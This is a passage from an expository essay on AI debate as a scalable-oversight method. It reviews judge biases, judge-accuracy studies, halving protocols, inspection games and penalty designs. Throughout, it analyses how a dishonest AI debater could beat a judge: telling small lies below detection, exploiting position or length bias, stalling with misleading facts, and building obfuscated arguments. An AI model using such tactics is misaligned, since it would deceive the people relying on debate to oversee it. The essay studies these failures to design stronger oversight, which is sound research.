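plus terms that shrink with both numbers. Suppose the first kind of variation has a standard deviation of 30 points and the second a standard deviation of 3. One judge and 100 questions give an error of about 4.2 points. Raising the number of questions to 10,000 reduces it only to 3.0, because the judge's own leaning remains. Nine judges with different leanings reduce it to about 1.0.

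Asking the same model eight times, as the study of debate training and reward hacking did, counts as one judge in this calculation. If every judge prefers exaggerated summaries, the formula counts that shared preference as part of the exaggerating system's quality rather than as an error.

### Errors that recur

Position bias, a judge's preference for whichever answer it sees first, or second, is a systematic error that is easy to study because a researcher can swap the answers and ask again. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) examined 15 language-model judges in more than 150,000 evaluations. They repeated some of the questions to check whether the models were simply inconsistent, and concluded that the position bias of capable judges was not due to chance.

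Repeated votes don't remove a judge's bias toward the first answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study of two judges, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The newer GPT-4.1-mini's favoured it on 17, which could easily be chance.

Position bias varies in both strength and direction. *BayesJudge* (2026) compared three models as judges of summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no overall preference for either position, while Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second. Swapping the answers exposed a bias in 908 of Haiku's comparisons. Haiku chose the second answer both times in 794 of these and the first answer both times in only one. GPT-4o-mini also preferred the second answer, whereas in *The Coin Flip Judge?* it preferred the first. A correction fitted to one task could therefore make the bias worse on another. Presenting every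 debate in both orders is safer because it cancels the bias in either direction.

A designer can only cancel a bias that somebody has identified. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers the harder case in which people are wrong about a small share of questions and nobody knows which ones. He assumes this share is at most ε for questions drawn from some distribution μ. Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose a rule that marks up to a share ε of the questions in μ, and whenever the debate depends on a marked question, he can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions within that limit.

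This protects against systematic error without locating it, but it is demanding. If Alice's conclusion about tutoring depends on a single human judgment, Bob can mark that one question and win even though Alice is honest. Wei Dai suggested in a comment on the proposal that the judgments relevant to a particular question may be a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so Bob can overturn every one of them. He also asked how anyone could set ε when there are no known correct answers to compare with. Irving replied that more people, expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, he said, a developer could raise ε until debate stopped being useful and then lower it a little, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

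The choice of μ is just as difficult. People may be right about nearly all the questions they normally meet but usually wrong about the strange ones that trained debaters steer them towards. Similarly, the careful judge in the payoff model handles blatant lies well but not the smaller ones that training leads Alice to tell. An error rate measured on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how often judges err in such cases.

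The 2018 handwritten-digit experiment shows how an optimised opponent finds a judge's recurring errors. A search program played both sides. It simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so it could test which pixels would mislead the judge. The liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any of them worked. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

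When the six pixels were random, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, the ones that belong to the digit. The honest debater therefore couldn't point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

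Debate had removed most of the judge's errors, but a liar could rely on those that remained. A debater can repeat a lie that works because the judge confuses 5 with 8, but learns little from one that works because the judge was unlucky once, since it won't work next time. Allowing empty pixels might have removed these remaining errors, but the researchers could see them only because they knew the right digit for every image.

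### How well current judges do

The largest recent comparison of human and AI judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), used clear-cut falsehoods. Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from language models. They first asked people about their general beliefs on the topic, so that about half the judges in each group started with a false belief.

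Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Groups of people who voted after a debate, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence, improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. Most of that gain seems to come from the debate rather than the voting, because the groups were drawn from people who had already judged debates individually and were right 61.3% of the time. An unweighted majority vote reached only 62.5%, and further discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy.

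Results were mixed when language models were the judges. With no beliefs planted in their instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not statistically significant), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Many of these judges probably knew the facts already, so a debate could add less.

Carro and colleagues tested panels of judges made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, which they gave true or false beliefs through instructions. When most of a panel held a false belief, voting preserved it, and going from three copies to seven brought no reliable improvement. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

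These results concern statements that were simply true or false, argued by models that nobody had trained against the judges. We can't tell from them how the same people would have ruled on 4 points against 5. The study could hardly have measured such a small effect either, because with about a hundred people in each human condition, the standard error of a single rate is around 5 points.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, varied the size of the difference more directly. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and asked 13 language models to compare every pair in both orders. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set. The hard set is closer to debate by self-play, where both sides are copies of one model.

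| Judge | Contradicted itself, easy pairs | Contradicted itself, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 33.2% |

*Share of pairs for which swapping the two answers changed the verdict. For the students, different people judged the two orders, so the figures include disagreement between people.*

A judge that picked winners by coin toss would contradict itself half the time, so GPT-5-Chat was not far from guessing on the hard pairs. All 13 models did worse when the answers were closer, though they date from 2025 and newer ones may well be steadier. A judge can be wrong in both orders, so consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. But the two were closely related on questions with known answers, where models that contradicted themselves more also made more mistakes.

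Panels barely helped on hard pairs, where help was most needed. A panel of three strong models contradicted itself on 24.5% of these pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member. Feng and colleagues got better results with a cheaper method. They asked the judge to write down its criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair, which reduced contradictions by 16.1%. Many judges had apparently been changing their standards from one pair to the next. In a debate, the judge could use fixed criteria to settle in advance whether a rounded figure counts as an error.

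Other studies also suggest that close answers are harder to judge, though their evidence has limits. Shi and colleagues found that the gap in quality between two answers strongly affects position bias, but part of this result comes from how they measure the gap. They calculate it from the judges' own verdicts and count an inconsistent pair as a tie, so a judge's inconsistency itself makes the answers look closer in quality. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) avoids this problem by using the review scores of scientific papers. Its judge was only slightly more consistent when the scores were further apart, but the study deliberately chose papers that differed substantially, so it may have missed most of the effect.

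When two answers seem equally good, judges often choose by something else, such as length. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, looked at pairs that human raters considered tied but the judge did not. The judge chose the longer answer in 68.7% of them, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Alice can therefore win by writing more if 4 points and 5 points look equally good to such a judge.

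Judges also seem to respond to signs of general competence. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) gave judges pairs of answers to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. The judges did well when the stronger model had written the right answer and worse when the weaker model had. The difference in the two models' overall performance explained more than 78% of the variation in the judges' accuracy. The study's explanation is that stronger models write more convincingly. Two copies of one model should be equally convincing on average, but a debater can still state a wrong figure very convincingly.

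The closest evidence on a lie like Alice's comes from medicine. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserted errors into records of AI systems carrying out clinical tasks and measured how well language-model judges told the faulty records from the originals. On a scale where 0 means no discrimination, the judges scored between 0.83 and 0.93 for wrong patient identifiers, doses, units and codes. They scored only 0.45 for clinical values that the system misreported, even when given the full record.

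The judges worked alone, and an opponent who pointed to the wrong value might have helped them. Adding more judges would not have helped, because a majority missed 18 of the more serious errors, all of them misreported values. Some judges apparently recognised an error but did not treat it as a reason to flag the record. Pointing out the error would do little for those judges, but clearer instructions about what counts as a failure might help.

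## What a debate of limited length can expose

Judges recognise large errors more easily than small ones. Debaters can sometimes make a small lie easier to catch by narrowing their dispute until the judge has to check only the false part. How small a lie they can expose this way depends on how many steps the debate has.

### One line of argument

The full case for an answer is a tree in which each claim rests on other claims and can draw objections, which in turn draw replies. A debate follows one path through the tree and leaves the rest unexamined. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where the best first move depends on every possible continuation, yet a single game between strong players is good evidence of which move was best because each player looks for the most damaging reply at every turn. Suppose Bob attacks only the word "reliably" in Alice's summary. The judge learns something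 about her figure of 5 points only if Bob would have attacked the figure had it been the weaker point.

The honest debater also wins more often when the liar must commit to one answer in advance. Irving and colleagues ran the handwritten-digit experiment with and without this commitment. Without it, the liar won whenever the judge guessed any wrong digit. The honest debater's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four, so the commitment mattered more in the shorter debate.

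### Counting by halves

The prime-counting protocol works for any count if the judge can check each item. Suppose the tutoring trial covered 1,024 pupils, of whom 612 improved, and Alice claims 613. She commits to a count for each half of the pupils, Bob picks a half whose count is false, and they repeat the process on that half.

The table follows one such debate. Its last column gives the chance that the careful judge from the payoff model detects the error, calculated as 0.05 + 0.9s², where the lie size s is the error's share of the disputed block.

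| Halvings | Pupils in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Error as share of block | Judge upholds Bob's objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 613 | 612 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 64 | 39 | 38 | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 12.5% | 6.4% |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 27.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 95.0% |

After ten halvings, Alice has to claim that one particular pupil improved, and that pupil's record shows otherwise. After four halvings, the judge still has to assess a claim about 64 pupils that is off by one. Checking a few records won't help much, because in a random sample of eight, the number of improved pupils expected from her claim differs from the number expected from the true count by only an eighth of a pupil, while chance alone moves the result by about 1.3 pupils. For a judge who rules by impression, nearly all the benefit comes from the last two halvings, so a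 debate that stops slightly too early loses most of it.

A judge willing to go through 64 records could stop after four halvings and count them. In general, a judge who can check m items out of N needs log₂(N/m) halvings. A judge who can check only one item needs 20 halvings for a million items and 30 for a billion. Irving and colleagues list this as a drawback of their method, since even a simple average over a large dataset requires a debate whose depth grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

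Stopping early also lets Alice tell a larger lie. She could overstate the total by 16 and place one false improvement in each of the sixteen blocks of 64. Whichever block Bob chose, the judge would again see a count off by one.

The protocol works well for pupils because each one either improved or didn't, so an error of one can't be divided further. If the records were ratings of how attentive each pupil seemed, Alice could raise every rating a little. After ten halvings, Bob could then point only to a single rating that was slightly too high. The debaters also need to know the figures for every subset, and the judge has to understand how they define the subsets. Both are easy with a numbered list of pupils and much harder with all the considerations in favour of a school policy, for example.

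The judge may not need to read everything the debaters write. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a form of cross-examination in which Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one faulty step. In the trial, she might write a running tally after each pupil. If the total is wrong, the tally must go wrong at some pupil. Bob names that pupil, and the judge checks the tallies before and after against the pupil's record. For a computation of s elementary logical steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, where log₂ s bits are Bob's pointer and the other 3 are the step's result and its two inputs.

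No protocol can do much better, because a judge that reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those before it, can reach at most about 2^ℓ different places. Its ruling can't depend on all 1,024 records unless it reads at least ten bits. Debate saves only the judge's time, since Alice still has to write every step and Bob has to find the bad one. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited ability and that the judge reads its bits without error.

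### When debaters can only reveal facts

The protocols above are short because Alice commits to claims about large blocks, which later statements can contradict. Kovařík and Carey's model of feature debates shows what happens without such claims, since its debaters may only reveal true facts. Each debater reveals N facts, and the judge reasons correctly from them, except that it ignores why the debaters chose them.

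If the answer depends on at most N facts, the debate reaches the true answer, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on even one more, the result can be as wrong as possible. Guaranteeing an exact count of the 1,024 pupils would therefore take 1,024 rounds, whereas repeatedly halving the group takes ten steps. Kovařík and Carey suggest adding high-level claims to the model and expect these to save a great deal of time.

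An honest debater can lose a short feature debate because a true conclusion can take more facts to prove than to obscure. Suppose a conclusion is true only if ten conditions all hold, each has an even chance beforehand, and all ten do hold. In five rounds the honest debater can establish five of them, while its opponent reveals irrelevant facts. Five conditions remain open, so the judge gives the true conclusion a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. If the conclusion had been false, the honest debater could have settled the matter by revealing one failed condition.

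A dishonest debater can also stall by raising facts that are true but misleading. For example, it might reveal that the school changed its test halfway through the trial. This sounds damaging, and the other debater has to use a turn to show that the researchers converted the scores to a common scale. Some distractions take several turns to explain away, and if the debate ends first, the judge is left with a false impression.

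When the facts are independent pieces of evidence, the order of speaking makes no difference and there is a single best answer, but it can still be wrong. Such evidence adds up if one measures belief in log-odds, where 0 means an even chance. Suppose ten small studies support tutoring and each adds 1, while three large ones count against it and each subtracts 2. All thirteen give 10 − 6 = 4, a probability of 98% that tutoring works. With three rounds, the judge hears three studies from each side, misses seven that support tutoring, and arrives at 3 − 6 = −3, or about 5%.

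Irving and colleagues suggest a possible answer to this. One debater summarises all the evidence and states how much confidence each item deserves, and the other may challenge any part of the summary. Citing a weak study then hurts a debater only if they have overstated its strength. Irving and colleagues think this works when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition, and are unsure about other cases.

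Kovařík and Carey also derive a bound for questions where each fact has at most half the influence of the one before it and each argument reveals one binary digit of one fact. They prove that, for an answer between 0 and 1, the winning answer is within (n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹ of the truth after 1 + 2 + … + n rounds. The bound is about 0.19 after 10 rounds and 0.011 after 45. A debate can therefore reach a rough answer fairly quickly, but it needs several times as many rounds to rule out an error of one hundredth.

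### Choosing a winner from a few examples

Economists had studied short debates well before AI researchers did. In *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001), a listener must choose between two outcomes. Five equally important aspects each favour one outcome, and the listener wants the outcome that most of them favour. Two debaters know all five aspects and can't lie, but the listener has time for only two arguments. There are 32 possible patterns of evidence. If one debater presents both arguments, the best rule picks the wrong outcome in 4 of them. If both debaters speak at once, the best rule makes the equivalent of 5 errors. If one speaks and the other replies, the best rule makes 3.

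All of these errors occur when the evidence divides 3–2. The best rules never fail when it divides 4–1 or 5–0, so a short debate under them goes wrong when the two answers have nearly equal support.

Under the best sequential rule, if the first debater cites aspect 1, the second wins only by citing aspect 2, although aspects 3, 4 and 5 matter just as much. Demanding a particular reply lets the listener learn about an aspect that the second debater could otherwise avoid. People seem to have a similar intuition. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether a report on Wednesday's or Thursday's television was the better reply to one on Tuesday's, about 69% chose Wednesday, even though the days were equally relevant.

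*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to much larger debates and proves bounds on the error. In its main example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage mostly raised or lowered productivity. One economist can cite 32 real cases and the other only 8, but each may present just 4. If both present 4 real cases, the politician can't tell which economist had more to choose from.

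The politician can find out by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance. One of their rules ranks all possible sets of four cases at random and picks the economist who submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets and the one with 8 can form 70, so the wrong economist wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. The error would be larger in a shorter debate, at about 5% if each economist could present two cases and 20% (8/40) if each could present only one.

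When each debater also knows which cases the other has, a more complex rule lowers the error in this example to at most 0.0035%. That bound shrinks faster than any power of the ratio between the two sides' options. If the debaters don't know this about each other, the error can shrink only in proportion to the ratio, and Heckett and Conitzer construct a game in which no rule does better.

Both bounds depend on one side having far more examples than the other. With 21 examples against 19, the random ranking picks the wrong economist 39% of the time. The ranking also requires a judge who verifies every example correctly and follows a rule unrelated to the merits, which a human judge may find hard to accept. Even deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every large game.

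### Debates about short stories

Early experiments with human judges used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with these arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counterarguments, and judges again performed about the same with or without the arguments.

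A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported a gain from debate on questions from the same set. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges could not read the story and started close to 50–50 in nearly all debates, so most of what they learned came from the debaters.

The extra rounds may not explain the success, because much else had also changed. Debaters could support their claims with quotations that the software verified. Judges could ask questions, say which side had more to prove, and decide when to stop, though each further round slightly lowered their score. They learned the right answer after every debate, so they could improve. Most of the debaters came from a university debating team. The comparison also differed, since the 2022 experiments compared judges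 who saw arguments with judges who saw none. The successful debates were only 68% as long as the sessions with a single expert, so the amount of text can't explain the ten-point difference between them.

The judges' mistakes are better evidence that length matters. In a third of them, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing its mind, so the debaters had no chance to answer its final reasoning. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed checking for this by asking judges for their opinion after each statement and distrusting the debate if the last statements still reverse it.

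### More rounds

Later experiments with language models have had mixed results on whether extra rounds help. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate with one turn and with two. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that removing the rebuttals caused no measurable loss on code and logic problems, because a single independent critique supplied most of the benefit. A third turn did help the weakened judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

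Too many rounds can worsen the results of a debate. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025), a system that judges whether news is fake, did best with four rounds on texts of up to 100 words and with five on texts of 100 to 300 words. More rounds than that could lower its performance, especially on short texts. In *MADRAG* (2026), which uses debate to grade essays, one round gave much more stable scores than two. *MADRAG* suggests that this is because longer debates become wordy, drift off the subject and contradict themselves.

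Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three neighbouring statements at a time. In theory, such a judge can still reach the right verdict, just as a beginner can referee Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the final score. But they thought human judges might well make more mistakes this way.

The halving example shows when that risk is worth taking. Suppose each halving adds a 10% chance that the judge gets lost and rules without regard to the truth. After ten halvings, there is only a 35% chance that the judge is still following the debate, and its discrimination on the final question drops from 90 points to 31. That is still far better than stopping after seven halvings, where discrimination would be below 2 points even if the judge never got lost. The gain depends on each halving doubling the error's share of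 what remains. If Alice and Bob spend another round repeating themselves about "reliably", the judge runs the same risk of getting lost, but the dispute gets no narrower.

### Admitting that a question can't be settled

Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who shows that the question is too hard for the debate. In their example, a 100-step debate is about a game that the losing player can drag out for more than 100 moves. Alice says that the game will take too long to resolve. She and Bob then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question. Otherwise, Alice has shown that it was too hard. She can't succeed just because some lines of play are long, since Bob will choose a short one if he can win with it.

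If the debate allows four halvings of 1,024 pupils, Alice could say that about 612 improved and that the debate is too short to tell 612 from 613. If Bob insisted on 613, she could show that they still disagree about the last block of 64 after the four halvings. He would gain nothing by claiming precision he can't support, and the judge would know not to rely on the last digit.

A debater who is good at stalling could make an answerable question look hopeless. This is still less harmful than winning with a false answer. Irving and colleagues write, "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." The greater difficulty is deciding how much to reward debaters for admitting ignorance. If the reward is too large, they will plead ignorance about everything, which a developer would at least notice. If it is too small, they will keep giving confident answers to questions they can't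 settle, and an opponent may be unable to prove that they should have admitted ignorance.

The experiments with human judges don't show how people would handle such a plea. In the debates about stories, each debater had to defend an assigned answer, and Carro and colleagues instructed their AI debaters not to concede or abandon their statement.

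## Why a justified objection may not be worth raising

Objecting can have drawbacks for Bob even when he is right. The payoff model included only one, c, which is the fall in his chance of winning when the judge rejects his objection, and it assumed that he already knew the size of every lie. In practice he also has to find the lie, and he may have to drop a better objection to make room for this one.

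### What an objection costs

Small lies take the most work to find. Bob can see at a glance that a gain of 40 points is implausible, but to catch "about 5 points" he has to look up the average in the trial report. Training doesn't penalize a model for effort itself, but Bob can read and write only so much, so checking Alice's figures leaves him less time for his own summary.

How much a debater loses by dropping a better objection depends on the rules. In the 2019 experiments, Barnes and colleagues gave each debater 250 characters for all its objections to an argument, and the debate then followed only one of the contested ones. Suppose Alice tells two lies: she says the tutoring trial covered the whole country when it covered one city (size 0.7), and she exaggerates the gain (size 0.4). The careful judge from the payoff model upholds an objection to the larger lie 49% of the time and to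 the smaller one 19%. Bob wins 69% of debates if he attacks the larger lie and 52% if he attacks the smaller, so he doesn't attack the smaller one, and it doesn't lower Alice's chance of winning. If the smaller lie had been her only one, he would have attacked it, and her chance of winning would have dropped from 50% to 48.4%.

Training therefore tends to remove the largest lies first. Once Alice stops misstating where the trial took place, Bob objects to the figure instead. But Alice also makes honest mistakes. As long as her summaries usually contain a conspicuous one, Bob will object to that, and training won't remove the smaller falsehoods around it.

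The better Bob is doing, the more he loses if the judge rejects his objection. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a contested objection decides the whole game, and they point out that a debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection with a better chance than that. By the same reasoning, a debater with a 90% chance of winning should ignore a lie that the judge would recognise 80% of the time. In the payoff model, staking an even game on one objection means c = 0.5, which raises the lie size at which Bob starts objecting before the careful judge from 0.31 to 0.67. The rule therefore suits disputes that later rounds can narrow, such as one about a count of pupils, better than a dispute about the word "reliably".

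### The inspection game

Game theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as one in which an inspector checks whether another party keeps to the rules, hoping to deter violations and detect any that occur. The first applications were in arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys these and later applications in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

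Here Bob is the inspector. Checking a statement costs him k, exposing a lie is worth b, and the judge upholds a justified objection with probability d. If a share q of Alice's statements are lies, a check gains him q × d × b on average, so he checks only if

q ≥ k / (bd).

If Alice never lied, Bob would gain nothing by checking and would stop, but if he never checked, she would lie whenever it helped her. In equilibrium she lies at the rate k/(bd), which leaves him indifferent about checking, and he checks just often enough to leave her indifferent about lying. Suppose a check costs one percentage point of his chance of winning (k = 0.01) and exposing a lie turns an even debate into a certain win (b = 0.5).

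| Detection rate | Share of statements that are lies |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 14% | 14% |
| 5% | 40% |

*The careful judge upholds 14% of objections to a lie of size 0.31.*

Below a detection rate of 2%, Bob never checks, so Alice can lie in every statement. The table leaves out false alarms and the penalty for a rejected objection, both of which make checking less attractive or less informative. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) analyses inspectors who can both miss violations and raise false alarms, when an undetected violation does more damage the longer it lasts.

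The formula leaves out both what Alice gains from a lie and what she loses if Bob exposes it. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) bases the claim in its title on a game between criminals and the police. In that game, a harsher penalty lets the police patrol less, and the crime rate stays the same. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) calls this result a paradox that undermines deterrence policy, and argues from evolutionary game theory that it disappears in finite populations.

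Debate avoids the paradox more simply. The game is zero-sum, so Bob gains whatever Alice loses from an exposed lie, and a harsher penalty for her gives him more reason to check. Doubling b would halve every rate in the table. But under win-or-lose scoring, b can't exceed 0.5 in an even debate, because Bob can do no better than win.

An inspector can also announce a rate of checking in advance and stick to it, which *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995), an earlier version of the 2002 survey, calls leadership. Bob can't do this alone, since he would stop checking as soon as Alice became honest, but a developer could make him check a random share of her statements. If an unchallenged lie gains her 2 points and an exposed one loses her 50, honesty is the better choice for her once he checks about 4% of statements at a detection rate of 90%, or 27% at a detection rate of 14%. The developer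 has to keep paying for these checks even when they find nothing.

### When almost every statement is true

The inspection game assumes that Bob objects only when he has found a lie. If he also objects to some true statements, his objections become less credible as Alice becomes more honest.

Suppose 1% of Alice's statements are lies, and Bob objects to all of them and to 10% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 statements, he objects to 10 lies and 99 true statements, so only 9% of his objections are justified. A judge who knows this should side with Bob only if the evidence is at least about ten times more likely when the statement is a lie than when it's true. If 10% of the statements were lies, slightly more than half of his objections would be justified, and much weaker evidence would be enough.

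The careful judge falls well short of this standard for small lies. It upholds 14% of objections to a lie of 0.31 and 5% of objections to true statements, a ratio of less than three to one. If all of Alice's lies were of that size, about 78% of the objections it upheld would be wrong.

A judge that tries to correct for this can end up ignoring small lies altogether. Suppose a judge in the signal detection model has a noise level of 0.5, knows that any lie Alice tells has size 0.2, and sets its threshold to be right as often as possible. If half of Bob's objections were justified, the best threshold would be 0.1, and the judge would uphold 58% of the justified ones. When only 9% are justified, the best threshold is close to 3, and the judge upholds fewer than one in ten million of the justified ones. Even then, it would uphold 44% of them if the lies had size 1. Alice could therefore tell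 small lies with little risk until she told so many that Bob's objections became credible again.

The judge has reason to doubt Bob's objections mainly because he objects to 10% of true statements. If he objected to only 1% of them, about half of his objections would be justified, even though Alice lies only once in a hundred statements. By discouraging false objections, a penalty for rejected objections can therefore make the judge more willing to listen to Bob. The payoff model leaves out this benefit because its judge doesn't adjust to how often Bob is right.

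### A judge that trusts the debaters

The same difficulty affects the verdict on the whole debate. After successful training, the judge has learned that Alice's answers are usually right, so it has good reason to believe her when Bob objects. Even if he proves one of her statements false, the judge may reasonably treat the error as a slip that doesn't affect her answer. If the judge rules for the side it believes, it then stops enforcing the honesty that made Alice believable.

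A judge that believes neither debater has different problems. It can't use claims it can't check, such as a count of half the pupils. Early in training, when both debaters argue badly, it also learns little about whose answer is right from Bob catching Alice in a lie, so an honest verdict may not reward him for it.

An alternative rule, that the first debater caught in a falsehood loses, would reward debaters for saying as little as possible. Alice could state that 613 pupils improved and refuse to give the counts for each half, because every further claim would give Bob something to attack.

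A better answer is to have the judge assume that unchallenged claims are defensible, as in the 2019 experiments. If Alice then refuses to break the total into checkable parts, she loses to an opponent who does. It is still an open question how much the judge may infer from the fact that a claim would survive a debate of a given length.

Barnes and colleagues went further, instructing the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, accept whatever both agree on, and rule against a debater if there is compelling evidence that it has lied or misled. They concede that the assumption may be false, but think this doesn't change optimal play as long as the judge prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* objects that this approach requires strange behaviour from a human judge, and instead has the judge assess each claim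 on its merits.

Other remedies address the judge's trust in whoever speaks first. For a yes-or-no question, the developer can assign one debater to each answer, so the judge doesn't know beforehand which side is right. For open questions, both debaters can answer at once, or the developer can hide who answered first. These changes stop the judge from favouring a speaker, but they don't help it recognise a small lie.

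Barnes and colleagues also worried that their judge might reward complete honesty without reliably rewarding a debater for becoming less dishonest, which would leave training with no path to honesty. A commenter replied that the more dishonest debater will usually be the first to tell a lie its opponent can catch. For example, suppose Alice tells such a lie in 20% of her statements and Bob in 10% of his, and they speak at the same time. Excluding debates where both tell their first such lie at the same time, Alice lies first in 69%. But this pressure toward honesty applies only to lies that an opponent can catch, and it depends on the judge punishing lies about side issues, since a debater who gets caught will argue that the point doesn't matter.

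### Flaws that neither debater can find

Sometimes no practical amount of checking finds the flaw. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains only a few false steps, without knowing which steps they are. The opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false steps.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a very large number that both debaters know is not prime, though neither knows its factors. Alice claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but Bob would have to find a factor to know which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But they found arguments with the same structure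 for all the physics questions they were studying, and those were harder to tell apart from honest ones. An honest argument may also be long and depend on every step, and the dishonest debater can always claim that it must contain an error somewhere.

Suppose Alice overstates by 16 how many of 1,024 pupils improved, and Bob can only roughly estimate the number for any large group. If he knew at each stage which half contained an error, ten halvings would always lead him to a pupil whose result Alice had misstated. If he has to choose at random, he reaches such a pupil only 1.6% of the time (16 in 1,024). Barnes and colleagues described the same problem in their progress report, where a dishonest debater spreads an error over a count too large for either side to check exactly.

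Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when a random search would probably find a flaw, either because the argument is short or because only many flaws together could make it wrong. Later protocols build on the second condition.

### Changing the price of an objection

If a designer lowers the penalty for rejected objections, more objections will be false. Raising the penalty reduces false objections but lets larger lies go unchallenged. The table shows this trade-off for the careful judge.

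| Penalty for a rejected objection (c) | False-alarm rate at which Bob gains by attacking true statements | Lie size at which Bob starts to object | Upper end of the dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 29% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.71 |

With the noisier judge from the payoff model, a penalty of 0.2 stops Bob's false objections. It also stops him from objecting to any lie smaller than 0.29, and Alice then gets a higher payoff from exaggerating than from telling the truth.

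Barnes and Christiano introduced a different deduction, which they call a *recursion payment*. A debater gives up a small part of its score to choose which claim the debate examines next, and the debate ends when neither debater is willing to do so. This stops a dishonest debater from prolonging the debate forever by returning to the same question. But Bob loses that part of his score even if he turns out to be right, so exposing a lie isn't worthwhile for him if it would earn him less than the payment.

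### Scoring objections and claims separately

The scoring system in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* gives a debater 1 point for a refutation and takes 2 points from the debater refuted, so that conceding is better than replying dishonestly. Abram Demski, who wrote the essay, notes in the comments that with a penalty of only 1 point, a strategy of lying only when one would otherwise concede could spread among honest debaters.

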